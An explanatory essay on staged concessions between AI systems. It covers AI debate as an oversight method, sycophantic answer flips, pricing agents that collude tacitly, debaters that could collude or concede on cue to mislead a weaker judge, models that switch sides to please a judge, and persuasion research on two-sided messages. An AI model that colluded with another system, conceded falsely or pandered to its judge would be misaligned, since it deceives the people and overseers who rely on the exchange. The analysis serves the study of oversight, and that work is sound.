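# Staged Concessions Between AI Systems: Persuasion, Debate Oversight and Collusion

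## What a staged concession is

A speaker makes a concession when it gives up its position, wholly or on one point, and accepts the other side's. A staged concession is one fixed in advance by a script, an operator or an understanding between the speakers, rather than caused by the arguments. The distinction matters in practice because AI systems now argue with one another while people, or other AI systems, read the exchange and decide what to believe.

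In an invented example, the owner of an old house asks two AI systems whether a heat pump would lower the heating bill. System A argues that it would. System B objects that old houses lose too much heat, and A replies that an installer can size the pump for the loss. B then objects that electricity costs more than gas, and A replies that a heat pump delivers about three units of heat for each unit of electricity it draws. B writes that it is convinced. The owner cannot check the figures and did not quite follow the point about sizing, but orders the pump because B started out sceptical and ended up agreeing.

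Whether this was a sensible way to decide depends on why B gave way, which the owner cannot see. B may not even have changed its answer. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had two or three language models discuss 50 opinion questions and recorded at every turn how strongly the model said it agreed with the previous message and which answer it now held. In the two-model discussions, the models switched answers in only about 5% of turns, mostly after a model reported strong agreement with an objection it had just received. Models from the same developer switched in all 35 such cases, but models from different developers switched in only 11 of 20. The numbers are small, but they show that a model can report strong agreement with an objection and still keep its answer.

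### Four exchanges that read alike

If B did change its answer, it may have yielded to a good argument. One of Qian's models dropped its answer to a survey question after another model pointed out how people ordinarily read that question, which the first model's reasoning had missed. Such a concession is informative, but how informative depends on how often B also yields to bad arguments.

B may instead have a habit of agreeing, which researchers call sycophancy. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define it among debating models as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the assigned task. They give the example of a model that abandons a correct answer to match another's wrong one. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes the habit largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly and ends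 up penalising dissent. UNESCO and University College London tested for something similar between people and models by challenging climate answers that 15 models had got right. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection, according to Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*. When Illingworth applied the same kinds of pressure to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, however, only one of the three gave in.

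A concession made out of habit is not staged in the strict sense, because nobody arranged it. It is just as uninformative to the homeowner as a staged one, since B would have conceded whether or not heat pumps save money.

An operator can also write the change of mind into B's instructions. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, did so in an experiment on healthy eating. Participants chatted with an agent that tried to persuade them and, in most conditions, with a second agent, Yuu, which the first agent was also trying to persuade. Yuu started with questions and counterarguments. In the conditions where Yuu gave in, the software replaced its prompt at the third turn with one that instructed it to understand and agree, so it conceded regardless of how good the persuader's case had been.

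Milder instructions also affect how often models agree. When Qian told models to seek common ground and concede where the other side had a point, they reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the line-up. When told to stress-test every position and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason, they did so in 10% to 19%. A reader who sees only the replies can't tell which instruction the models were given.

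The remaining possibility is that A and B coordinated without any operator arranging it. Between debaters, this is collusion, meaning coordination towards an outcome that the oversight method exists to prevent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes collusion similarly but more broadly, as secret collaboration between AI agents that gets around the rules or aims a designer set. Collusion may be explicit, where the parties exchange messages, or tacit, where they don't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that AI systems can collude without their developers intending it, because they may learn that colluding is advantageous.

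The clearest examples come from pricing. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had two language-model agents set prices against each other over many periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. This markup was fragile, falling to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit and to 7% when one had less data than the other. The result shows that two language models can reach an outcome that suits both without an operator scripting it. However, neither agent conceded an argument, and whether debaters would have any reason to coordinate depends on how their designers reward them.

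Separating these cases requires a comparison with what B would have done otherwise, which more careful reading cannot provide. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison. A flip is a language model's change of answer during a discussion, whatever the cause. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions, and wherever they disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasons. Reconsidering alone flipped 37% of the answers. Of the answers that it did not flip, 29% changed to another copy's answer when the model saw the others' answers without reasons. Another 487 changed only when the model saw the reasons too.

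Of those 487 flips, which look like the best candidates for honest persuasion, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another. The flips that followed bare answers did slightly better, with 349 corrections and 295 new errors. So a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, but nor does it necessarily mean that the argument behind it was good.

### Who relies on the concession

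Members of the public, who are one audience, stand to lose money or health on a decision they would not otherwise have made. They could also lose a useful shortcut, since people who cannot judge a technical question often go by whether the doubters changed their minds. Sasaki and Inaba present their conceding agent as a way to make persuasion work better. They suggest, for example, an AI that accepts a new technology first to ease the user's anxiety and promote adoption, and a heat pump salesman could use the same design.

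People may give a lot of weight to an AI's change of mind. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' opinions while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. Participants argued back less when they believed they were talking to an AI, because they thought it was less open to persuasion. If people expect an AI to keep its position, they may take its concession as strong evidence. This inference is a guess, since the participants did not watch one AI concede to another.

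The other audience is the judge in an oversight procedure, the person or weaker AI model that reads an exchange between stronger systems and decides the outcome. When the judge's decisions serve as the reward in training, an error has effects well beyond the exchange that produced it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, whereas accepting a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. A false "I am convinced" pushes the judge towards accepting a bad answer.

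In the experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In the other two it made no difference, and the judge's own checking dropped by tens of percentage points once the critic had spoken, because the judge treated the critic's stance as testimony instead of checking it. A critic that objects for a while and then agrees could presumably mislead such a judge easily.

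### Debate as an oversight method

The procedure goes back to a paper written at OpenAI, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). To train systems for tasks whose results a person cannot assess, *AI safety via debate* proposes letting a second system look for the flaws. OpenAI's shorter account for general readers, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury hearing expert witnesses. The jurors know less than the experts but may still be able to tell who has the better argument.

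Both debaters see the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be told, for example, to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

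In the example from the paper, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step the judge learns something the previous step left out. The debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

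The original game lets a debater concede by resigning, but the debater who resigns loses. A debater who changes course should lose too. If Alice had dropped Alaska halfway through and proposed Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali had been a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn as they go, but they are interested in the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available.

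The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning any state in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. They say the claim is empirical and might hold in some settings and fail in others.

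An analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, brings out how much work the opponent does. Replace the judge with a simple procedure H that looks at a question q and the statements so far and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. In a debate with one statement from each side, Alice wins if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if she has a statement x that survives every possible reply y from Bob. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". With enough turns, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory however long it takes. A judge who checks a single system's answers directly reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

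But the judge sees only one y, the reply Bob chose. That reply can stand in for all the others only if Bob looked for the most damaging one and wanted it to succeed. If Bob raises two weak objections and then gives in, the transcript still looks like a debate, but the judge has learned only that Alice's claim survives two weak objections rather than every possible reply.

This is why the reward has to set the debaters against each other. Irving and colleagues consider rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but reject the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to reward it. The debaters could then collude on statements that sound consistent but are all false.

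Their one experiment also bears on how much freedom a debater should have to change its position. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debates, two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start and stick to it, and 74.4% when the liar could adapt its story during the game.

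Many later experiments go further and assign each debater a fixed position, so neither can concede at all. Some researchers, including Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, have tried letting debaters switch sides. The evidence on whether debate works is mixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up several experiments in which judges did better with two opposed debaters than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues note that the gains have been clearest where the debaters could see evidence hidden from the judge, and weak or absent in other settings.

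### Over-trust

Over-trust means believing a conclusion more strongly than the concession justifies as evidence. To show it, an experimenter has to know both how far the concession moved people's beliefs and how far it should have moved them. Most persuasion experiments measure only how far beliefs moved.

In Sasaki and Inaba's study, for example, attitudes changed more when Yuu gave in, which is good evidence that a scripted concession has an effect. But the agents were recommending regular, balanced meals, so participants who moved towards that view may well have ended up closer to the truth. The study included no false conclusion for them to accept.

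To test whether readers over-trust concessions, an experimenter needs claims whose truth is already known, with concessions attached to both true and false ones. The test also needs a comparison group that reads the same arguments without the concession, because A's replies to B's objections may be good reasons to believe the claim, and a reader persuaded by them isn't over-trusting the concession. If some concessions are genuine, readers should give them some weight, so the experimenter has to work out how often such a concession accompanies a true claim before calling anyone's belief excessive.

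Oversight researchers are better placed to measure the harm a staged concession does to a judge, since they usually test judges on questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues counted how often a judge endorsed a wrong solution, and found that the critic cut that rate by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three pairings where debate helped. Repeating this count with a critic that concedes on cue would measure the harm.

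## How much a concession should change a listener's mind

A concession supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this support by dividing the probability of a concession if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Under Bayes' rule, a listener should multiply their prior odds on the claim by this ratio to get their updated odds.

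The homeowner in the heat pump example has read both systems' arguments and still can't tell which is right, so their odds that the claim is true are 1 to 1, a belief of 0.5. If B is an honest opponent, it concedes with probability h1 when the claim is true and h0 when it is false. With the invented values h1 = 0.6 and h0 = 0.1, the ratio h1/h0 is 6, so a concession raises the odds to 6 to 1 and the homeowner's belief to 6/7, or about 0.86.

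Now suppose that operators stage a share s of such exchanges, that staged exchanges always end in a concession, and that the owner can't tell them from honest ones. If the claim is true, a concession comes either from an honest exchange, with probability (1 − s)h1, or from a staged one, with probability s. The same holds for a false claim with h0 in place of h1, so the likelihood ratio becomes

L = ((1 − s)h1 + s) / ((1 − s)h0 + s).

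If operators stage a fifth of exchanges (s = 0.2), L is 0.68/0.28, or about 2.4, and the owner's belief should rise only to 0.71. If they stage half (s = 0.5), it should rise only to 0.59. An owner who takes every concession as honest will believe the claim at 0.86 in both cases, which is 15 percentage points too high in the first and 26 in the second.

A little staging reduces L most when honest opponents are best at telling true claims from false ones. The numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't fall below s, so L can't exceed 1/s. If operators stage a tenth of exchanges, L is at most 10, however good the honest opponents are. For an opponent that concedes to only 1% of false claims, L would be 60 without staging but about 6 with a tenth of exchanges staged.

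A refusal to concede keeps its full value as evidence because every staged exchange ends in a concession. An opponent that refuses must therefore be honest, and the owner's belief should fall to 0.31 regardless of the value of s.

### Staging only the false claims

The formula so far assumes that operators stage concessions equally often for true and false claims, which probably makes a concession look like stronger evidence than it is. An honest opponent concedes to a true claim 60% of the time and to a false one 10% of the time, so an operator with a false claim has more reason to script the concession.

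In the worst case, operators stage only exchanges about false claims. At even prior odds, half of all exchanges are about false claims, so staging a share s of all exchanges means staging a share 2s of those about false claims. The ratio is then h1 / ((1 − 2s)h0 + 2s).

| Share of all exchanges staged | Right belief if staging ignores the truth | Right belief if only false claims are staged |
|---|---|---|
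| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

If operators stage more than about 28% of exchanges in this way, reading that B is convinced should make the owner more doubtful of the claim.

A habit of agreeing has a similar effect even without staging, because it brings h1 and h0 close together. If B concedes to 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones, its concession should raise the owner's probability that the claim is true only from 0.5 to 0.53. Values for h1, h0 and s have to come from experiments on how language models concede and from audits of the exchanges people see.

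### Statements against interest

Listeners ask why a speaker took a position rather than doing this arithmetic. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes how listeners form an expectation before hearing a message, based on what they know about the speaker and the situation. If the speaker says what they expected, they can explain the message by the speaker's background or audience, so they discount the facts as a cause. If the speaker says the opposite, the facts look like the likelier explanation, and the message persuades more. The psychologist Harold Kelley called these two inferences discounting and augmentation.

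Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested the account in 1978 with a story about a small town in the American West. The town's main company could overhaul its waste disposal at once, at some financial risk, or change gradually and risk polluting the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The experimenters told some participants that he had worked with industrial interests and others that he had worked with environmental ones. They also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

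The speech persuaded participants more when it went against what they expected. When the lawyer had an environmental background, they thought he was sincere but had a skewed view of the facts. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, they thought he was insincere. In both cases they treated his position as less valid.

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published an earlier, better-known case in 1966. According to a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly, a criminal in their study who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. Wood lists the study among about ten from 1942 to 1976 that fit the same pattern. In general, speakers who took unexpected positions seemed more honest, expert and impartial, and changed more minds.

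Wood notes that some experiments failed to find this effect, perhaps because listeners never formed the expectation that the speaker was supposed to violate. In one of these, from 1968, a speaker who said what listeners expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker they knew nothing about. Wood also suspects that listeners who strongly disagree with a position won't believe the facts led a speaker to it, however unexpected it is from that speaker.

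In the formula, a speaker with a reason to resist a claim should have a low h0, so it is sensible to credit the concession. But participants learned about the criminal's and the lawyer's pasts separately from the message. The homeowner's only evidence that B is a sceptic is B's opening objections, and the same operator can write both the objections and the concession.

### Biased advisers

Political scientists reached a similar result by asking which advisers a decision-maker should listen to. *The Value of Biased Information* (Calvert, 1985) showed that a rational decision-maker may do best with a biased adviser, even if biased advice is no easier to get and has no value in itself. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the argument to foreign policy. When an adviser known to favour a policy recommends against it, the leader learns something about its dangers that a neutral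 adviser's warning could not convey.

*Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) presents a version simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a project's value, ε, is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The adviser knows ε, but the listener doesn't. The adviser also has a bias, a, which is positive if the adviser likes the project for other reasons and negative if the adviser dislikes it for other reasons. The adviser recommends the project if a + ε is at least zero and advises against it otherwise.

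An adviser with a bias of −0.8 recommends the project only if its value is 0.8 or more, so a listener who hears that recommendation should expect a value of 0.9. An adviser with a bias of +0.8 recommends anything above −0.8, so the listener should expect only 0.1 after the same recommendation. If a neutral adviser recommends the project, the listener should expect 0.5.

The hostile adviser's recommendation is valuable because it comes only one time in ten, compared with nine in ten for the friendly adviser. The other nine times, the hostile adviser objects, but this lowers the project's expected value only to −0.1, so a decision-maker with a mild liking for the project would go ahead anyway. Letterie and Swank, like Calvert, therefore advise decision-makers to consult someone who leans the way they do, because that adviser's warning is strong enough to change the decision.

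A sceptic's objections should therefore change a listener's mind only a little, while its agreement should change it a lot. An operator who controls both systems can exploit this by having B raise several objections, which barely lower the listener's confidence in the claim, and then agree, which raises it as much as a real sceptic's rare agreement would. If B ends up agreeing with nearly everyone, it is not a sceptic in Calvert's sense.

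Letterie and Swank also consider a policymaker who has to win over a doubtful parliament. This policymaker has a reason to pick an adviser closer to parliament's view, because that adviser's approval will persuade it. This isn't dishonest, since everyone knows the adviser's bias and the adviser's report still depends on the facts. If the bias is so large that no value of ε could overcome it, the report no longer depends on the facts and the listener learns nothing from it. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (2013) reaches the same conclusion about political pundits whose reports are equally likely whatever the truth (s = 1 in the formula).

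The bias a listener should look for depends on the set-up. *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased Information* (2020) considers a listener who combines reports from several sources. That listener makes the fewest errors when the sources are fully biased against the outcome that seemed likelier beforehand, which differs from Calvert's advice. Both analyses depend on the listener knowing which way the sources lean.

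Voters seem to make the adjustment when they do know. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied newspaper endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 American presidential elections. They had survey answers from 32,014 people, the paper each person read most, and the date of its endorsement. They estimated each paper's leaning from its ownership and its readers' earlier preferences, then compared readers surveyed before the endorsement with similar readers surveyed after it. Endorsements moved readers towards the recommended candidate. The effect was larger when the endorsement went against the paper's leaning, and extremely biased papers had little or no influence.

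According to Nieman Lab's report on the study, *The New York Times* had only a 10% chance of endorsing George W. Bush in 2000, so its endorsement of Al Gore had little effect. *The Denver Post*, which looked likelier to choose Bush, endorsed Gore, and the *Chicago Sun-Times*, which looked likelier to choose Gore, endorsed Bush. Each produced a swing of about 3%. Even these surprising endorsements had a modest effect, and their readers had years of coverage from which to learn each paper's politics, whereas someone who first meets B in a transcript has no comparable record.

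Secret staging can also hurt the operator. *Biased Experts in a Sender-Receiver Model* (Rasmusen, 2008) analyses a biased party who uses an expert to gather and pass on information. That party does best when it cannot secretly impose its bias on the expert. The formula helps show why. An operator with a true claim and an honest sceptic would like the concession to raise listeners' belief to 0.86, but listeners who suspect that operators stage a fifth of exchanges should raise their belief only to 0.71.

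### What an AI agent loses by conceding

A person who recants in public may lose face, allies or income. This risk helps the listener in two ways. Someone who stands to lose by conceding will hold out against weak arguments, much as the hostile adviser holds out against projects of middling value, so h0 falls further than h1. The risk also makes concessions harder to stage, because the operator must find somebody willing to take it, and that keeps s low. Even so, some people will stage a concession if they are paid to, and speakers who say they changed their minds can be lying about what they used to think.

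An AI agent in an ordinary conversation risks none of this by conceding. It has no salary, and usually no allies or later career in which anyone will hold the concession against it. Sasaki and Inaba needed only one replacement prompt to make Yuu give in. The agent's developer might lose some reputation if its model publicly caved, but to take that into account, a reader would have to know who runs the agent and whether that company minds.

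An operator can also easily run the same unscripted exchange several times and publish one in which B concedes, a problem that rarely arises with human witnesses. If B concedes to a true claim 60% of the time and to a false one 10% of the time, and the runs are independent, five attempts produce at least one concession with probability 0.99 for the true claim and 0.41 for the false one. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.4, down from 6 for a single attempt, so five attempts weaken the evidence about as much as staging a fifth of all exchanges. After 20 attempts, the published concession should raise a listener's belief in the claim only from 0.5 to 0.53.

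Debate as an oversight method does penalize conceding, since a debater who resigns loses the game. A concession there resembles a statement against interest, provided that training has produced a debater that tries to win and that nothing else in the setup rewards it for losing. A model trained under those rules may behave differently when it later talks to a homeowner and no reward is at stake.

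Readers who expect an AI to be hard to persuade, as Tomaino's participants did, implicitly assume a low h0. If B actually concedes easily, they will trust its concession too much, even when s is zero.

### Two copies of one model

A second opinion is worth most when the second adviser would not make the same mistakes as the first. If three independent sceptics each concede, and each concession has a likelihood ratio of 6, the ratios multiply to 216 and a listener's belief should rise from 0.5 to more than 0.99. If the three are copies that always respond the same way, the first concession should raise belief to 0.86 and the other two should add nothing.

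The same problem arises with only two systems. Suppose A and B are copies of one model and have the same blind spot on a fraction c of questions, so that whatever persuades A also persuades B. On those questions B will concede whether the claim is true or false, as if an operator had written the concession, so c enters the formula in the same place as s. If c is 0.5 and operators also stage 20% of exchanges, B's concession depends on the truth in only 40% of exchanges, and belief should rise to just 0.57.

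Copies of a model do disagree, as the five copies of GPT-4o did in the experiment by Hao and colleagues. But language models usually generate text partly at random, so two copies can give different answers even when they have the same information. B's initial scepticism may come from chance or its assigned role, and its later agreement may be a return to the answer both copies usually give. This explanation fits Qian's observation that switching happened more readily between models from the same developer.

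The value of c has to be measured and probably varies by topic. Copies could still be useful witnesses if they had looked at different evidence, for example if B had read the heating bills of similar houses and A had not. Using models from different developers should reduce c, though not to zero if they learned from much the same text. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a related trade-off among human advisers. A leader can consult a politically aligned adviser whose information may be redundant, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. They find that the leader sometimes does better without the aligned adviser, because the better-informed one then stays truthful.

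### Whether belief shows through the argument

An AI's concession may deserve some weight even if the AI loses nothing by conceding. If models argue better for what they believe, B should raise weaker objections and give way sooner when it privately agrees with A. Its concession would then depend on its belief, and would be informative to the extent that its beliefs are accurate. Suppose B judges claims correctly 80% of the time, and concedes 60% of the time when it believes the claim and 10% when it doesn't. Then h1 is 0.5 and h0 is 0.2, and an unstaged concession should raise the listener's belief from 0.5 to 0.71.

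Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested the first step of this argument in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 moral and political questions without agreed answers, five times each, and took each model's most common answer to a question as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any question on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145. The models debated these in pairs, with three turns each, sometimes defending their own belief and sometimes the opposite. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

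All four models won more often when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. If the judge and the debaters share many opinions, which is plausible for models with similar training, a debater defending its own belief was often defending the judge's as well, and could win more often without arguing any better.

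A second comparison makes this explanation more likely. Carro and colleagues gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that a debater had written for and against its own belief, without telling it which was which. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant, and found more evidence in them. So a homeowner who judged B's real opinion by the quality of its objections could easily get it backwards, because a model that already agreed with A might write the more polished objections.

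The models' choice of sides also weakens the case. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues told a model about a judge who would probably disagree with its own belief, then let it choose which position to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge would favor, but they rarely switched when the description left out the judge's views. If concessions work the same way, B's agreement is better evidence when B doesn't know what the reader hopes to hear. An owner who starts by telling both systems "I'd really like a heat pump" makes B's agreement less informative.

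The experiment did not let the debaters concede, and its questions had no correct answers. So it can't show whether models concede more readily to true claims than to false ones, which is what h1 and h0 measure. Even if they do, that difference disappears when an operator decides the ending in advance. B's final "I am convinced" would then reveal nothing about what it believes, though its objections still might.

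## Raising the other side's case and answering it

A salesman could fit most of the heat pump exchange into a leaflet: "You may have heard that old houses lose too much heat for a heat pump. An installer can size the pump for the loss." Persuasion researchers call this a two-sided message because it mentions the opposing case, and refutational because it answers that case. A leaflet that admitted the heat loss and went straight on to the benefits would be non-refutational.

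A staged concession has the form of a refutational two-sided message split between two speakers. B raises the objection, A answers it, and B accepts the answer. The leaflet has no second speaker and no acceptance, so experiments on messages like it suggest how persuasive the objections and replies would be by themselves.

### What the experiments found

In a typical experiment, researchers write one version of a message that leaves out the opposing case and another that includes it. They give the versions to different people and ask what those people believe or plan to do. Mike Allen's 1991 paper, *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, pooled the results of such experiments. He found that experimenters had used "two-sided" for both refutational messages, which answer the opposing case, and non-refutational messages, which mention it without answering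 it. Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones, and non-refutational messages were less persuasive.

Daniel O'Keefe published another meta-analysis in 1999 and summarised it in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). He measured each effect as a correlation, r, which is 0 if the choice of message makes no difference and 1 if it settles the outcome. Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones by an average of 0.08 across 42 studies. Non-refutational messages were less persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average effect of −0.05 across 65 studies. The 107 studies had 20,111 participants in total, according to *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021).

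To turn these correlations into numbers of people, suppose that 50 in every 100 readers of a one-sided leaflet are keen enough to order a heat pump, and that readers' keenness follows a bell curve. A correlation of 0.08 corresponds to shifting the whole curve up by about 0.16 standard deviations, which makes six more readers in every 100 keen enough to order.

| Type of message | Studies | Average r | Readers in a hundred who order |
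|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | – | – | 50 |
| Refutational | 42 | 0.08 | 56 |
| Non-refutational | 65 | −0.05 | 46 |

The gain is smaller if few people would have ordered anyway. If the one-sided leaflet persuades 10 out of 100 readers, the refutational one should persuade about 13.

Even these figures may be slightly too high. *A Comparative and Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Advertising Appeals* (Hornik and Miniero, 2010) also gives averages for the same two sets of studies weighted by number of participants. These averages are lower, at 0.07 and 0.03 (ignoring the direction of the effect), which suggests that larger studies found smaller effects.

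Advertising seems to follow a different pattern. An advertisement that admits a drawback often leaves it unanswered, so going by O'Keefe's average, it should do worse than one that only praises the product. But Hornik and Miniero found a positive effect of 0.10 for two-sided advertisements. This was the smallest effect among the seven advertising techniques they compared, far below the 0.43 for sexual content. Their figure also combines persuasion with how much people liked the advertisement.

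One plausible reason for the difference is that people expect an advertiser to hide every fault, so any admission surprises them. The advertiser can also choose a harmless fault to admit. A manufacturer might concede that its heat pump comes in only one colour, which would lose few sales and make its other statements look more honest.

### Credibility and persuasion

A message can make its source look more honest without bringing anyone closer to its conclusion. Kuster and Eisend, in *Immediate and Delayed Effects of Message Sidedness*, describe advertising research in which people find the source of a two-sided advertisement more credible than the source of a one-sided one, but tend to like the advertisement less. Admitting a drawback makes the advertiser look honest, but the drawback still counts against the product. A reader who had never thought about heat loss, for example, may remember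 it longer than the advertiser's candour.

Answering the objection also seems to increase credibility. In *The impact of refutation on credibility*, 853 teenagers saw messages against binge drinking or marijuana that mentioned the other side's case. They found the messages and their sources more credible when the messages refuted that case than when they left it unanswered. The size of the benefit depended on how mixed the arguments about the topic were and on whether the message argued emotionally or rationally.

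Researchers have also measured openness, meaning willingness to consider a contrary position. Earlier work had found that the advantage of two-sided over one-sided messages in increasing openness grew with the moral conviction behind people's views. In three studies with 963 participants, Xu and Petty (2024), *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes*, extended this finding to topics with little moral content, using other measures of attitude strength, such as certainty. An operator could use this in a staged exchange to get a hearing from people who would dismiss a plain sales pitch, although someone who becomes willing to consider a heat pump may still decide not to buy one.

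These measures can diverge further when there are two speakers. A writer who raises an objection unprompted may seem candid, but A only answers objections that B has raised. If either speaker seems fair-minded, it is probably B, because it listened and changed its mind. An experimenter who asked only whether readers trusted A could miss most of the effect.

### Why answering objections might work

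The explanation with the most direct support is that a two-sided message makes its author seem fair. It draws on attribution theory, which also underlies the lawyer experiment. Listeners can attribute a one-sided message to the speaker's wish to persuade them, and so discount it. Allen had expected the audience's initial view to determine which kind of message worked better, but his results fitted this explanation instead.

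*Understanding two-sided persuasion* (Eisend, 2007) tested several explanations against pooled results from marketing research. A simple model based on attribution theory held up well across the studies. The other models improved when Eisend allowed for people who process a message with little effort. They seem to respond to the number of arguments in a two-sided message, while people who think harder respond to their quality. This is worrying for the homeowner, who did not quite follow the point about sizing. An operator could impress such a reader by having B raise five objections instead of two, even if A's answers were poor.

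Fairness can't be the whole explanation, however. A non-refutational message also mentions the other side, so it should look at least as fair as a refutational one, yet O'Keefe found that it persuades fewer people than a one-sided message. Either leaving the objection unanswered reduces persuasion more than looking fair increases it, or the benefit of a refutational message has another cause.

Raising an objection and answering it could persuade readers by weakening their own counterarguments. Someone who already worries about heat loss will hold that worry against a leaflet that ignores it, and may drop the worry after reading a convincing answer. Erlinde Cornelis, a marketing researcher, found a related pattern in work on ambivalence, which means having both positive and negative feelings about something. High ambivalence made people's attitudes and intentions less favourable after a two-sided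 message, but refuting the objections overcame this effect.

Two-sided messages might also make people pay more attention to the arguments. O'Keefe reviews evidence that the harder people think about a message, the more the quality of its arguments matters to them. If raising an objection makes people think harder, a refutational message should help a speaker with a strong case and hurt one with a weak case. Of the proposed explanations, this one, if true, would leave readers best protected against a staged exchange.

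Emotion may also play a part. Ellwood (2021), in *Study suggests persuasive messaging can help counter vaccine misinformation by mitigating anger*, reports on an experiment in which refutational messages improved attitudes to vaccines by making people less angry. A listener who feels that a speaker has taken an objection seriously may resent the message less, which would help the speaker whether or not the answer was good.

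The explanations make different predictions, so an experimenter could separate them by changing the leaflet:

- Some readers could learn that a regulator obliges every heat pump seller to print the objection. If the leaflet works by making the seller look fair, its advantage should shrink for these readers, because the seller had no choice.
- The leaflet could answer an objection that readers already held or one that had never occurred to them. If it works by disarming counterarguments, only the first version should help much.
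- The answer could be sound or faulty. If the leaflet works by making readers think, a faulty answer should do worse than no answer at all, at least among readers able to spot the fault.

Adding a second speaker would be a harder test of the attention explanation. B's objections might make the homeowner think, but B's "I am convinced" might suggest that no more thought is needed. Some AI judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments likewise checked less after hearing the critic.

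### How much the choice of message matters

The effect that all of these explanations address may be too small and unreliable to be worth much to a persuader. O'Keefe and Hoeken collected 30 meta-analyses, each on a different choice a message writer has to make, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. Together the meta-analyses covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The median effect was a correlation of 0.10, which would move about eight readers in a hundred under the assumptions used for the leaflet. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare it to a three-point difference on a scale built like an IQ test.

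Two-sided messages ranked last of the 30, with an average effect of −0.002. That average combines refutational messages, which answer the objections they raise and have an effect of 0.08, with non-refutational messages, which leave the objections unanswered and have an effect of −0.05. The two nearly cancel out because there are more studies of the non-refutational kind, so the average doesn't show that answering objections has no effect.

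The variation between studies is a more serious problem. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95% prediction interval for each choice, the range where the result of a new, similar study would plausibly fall. For two-sided messages, it ran from −0.277 to 0.273. In the leaflet example, adding the opposing case could leave anywhere from 28 to 71 readers in a hundred willing to order, compared with 50 for the one-sided version. The interval excluded zero for only two of the 30 choices, one of which was including more evidence.

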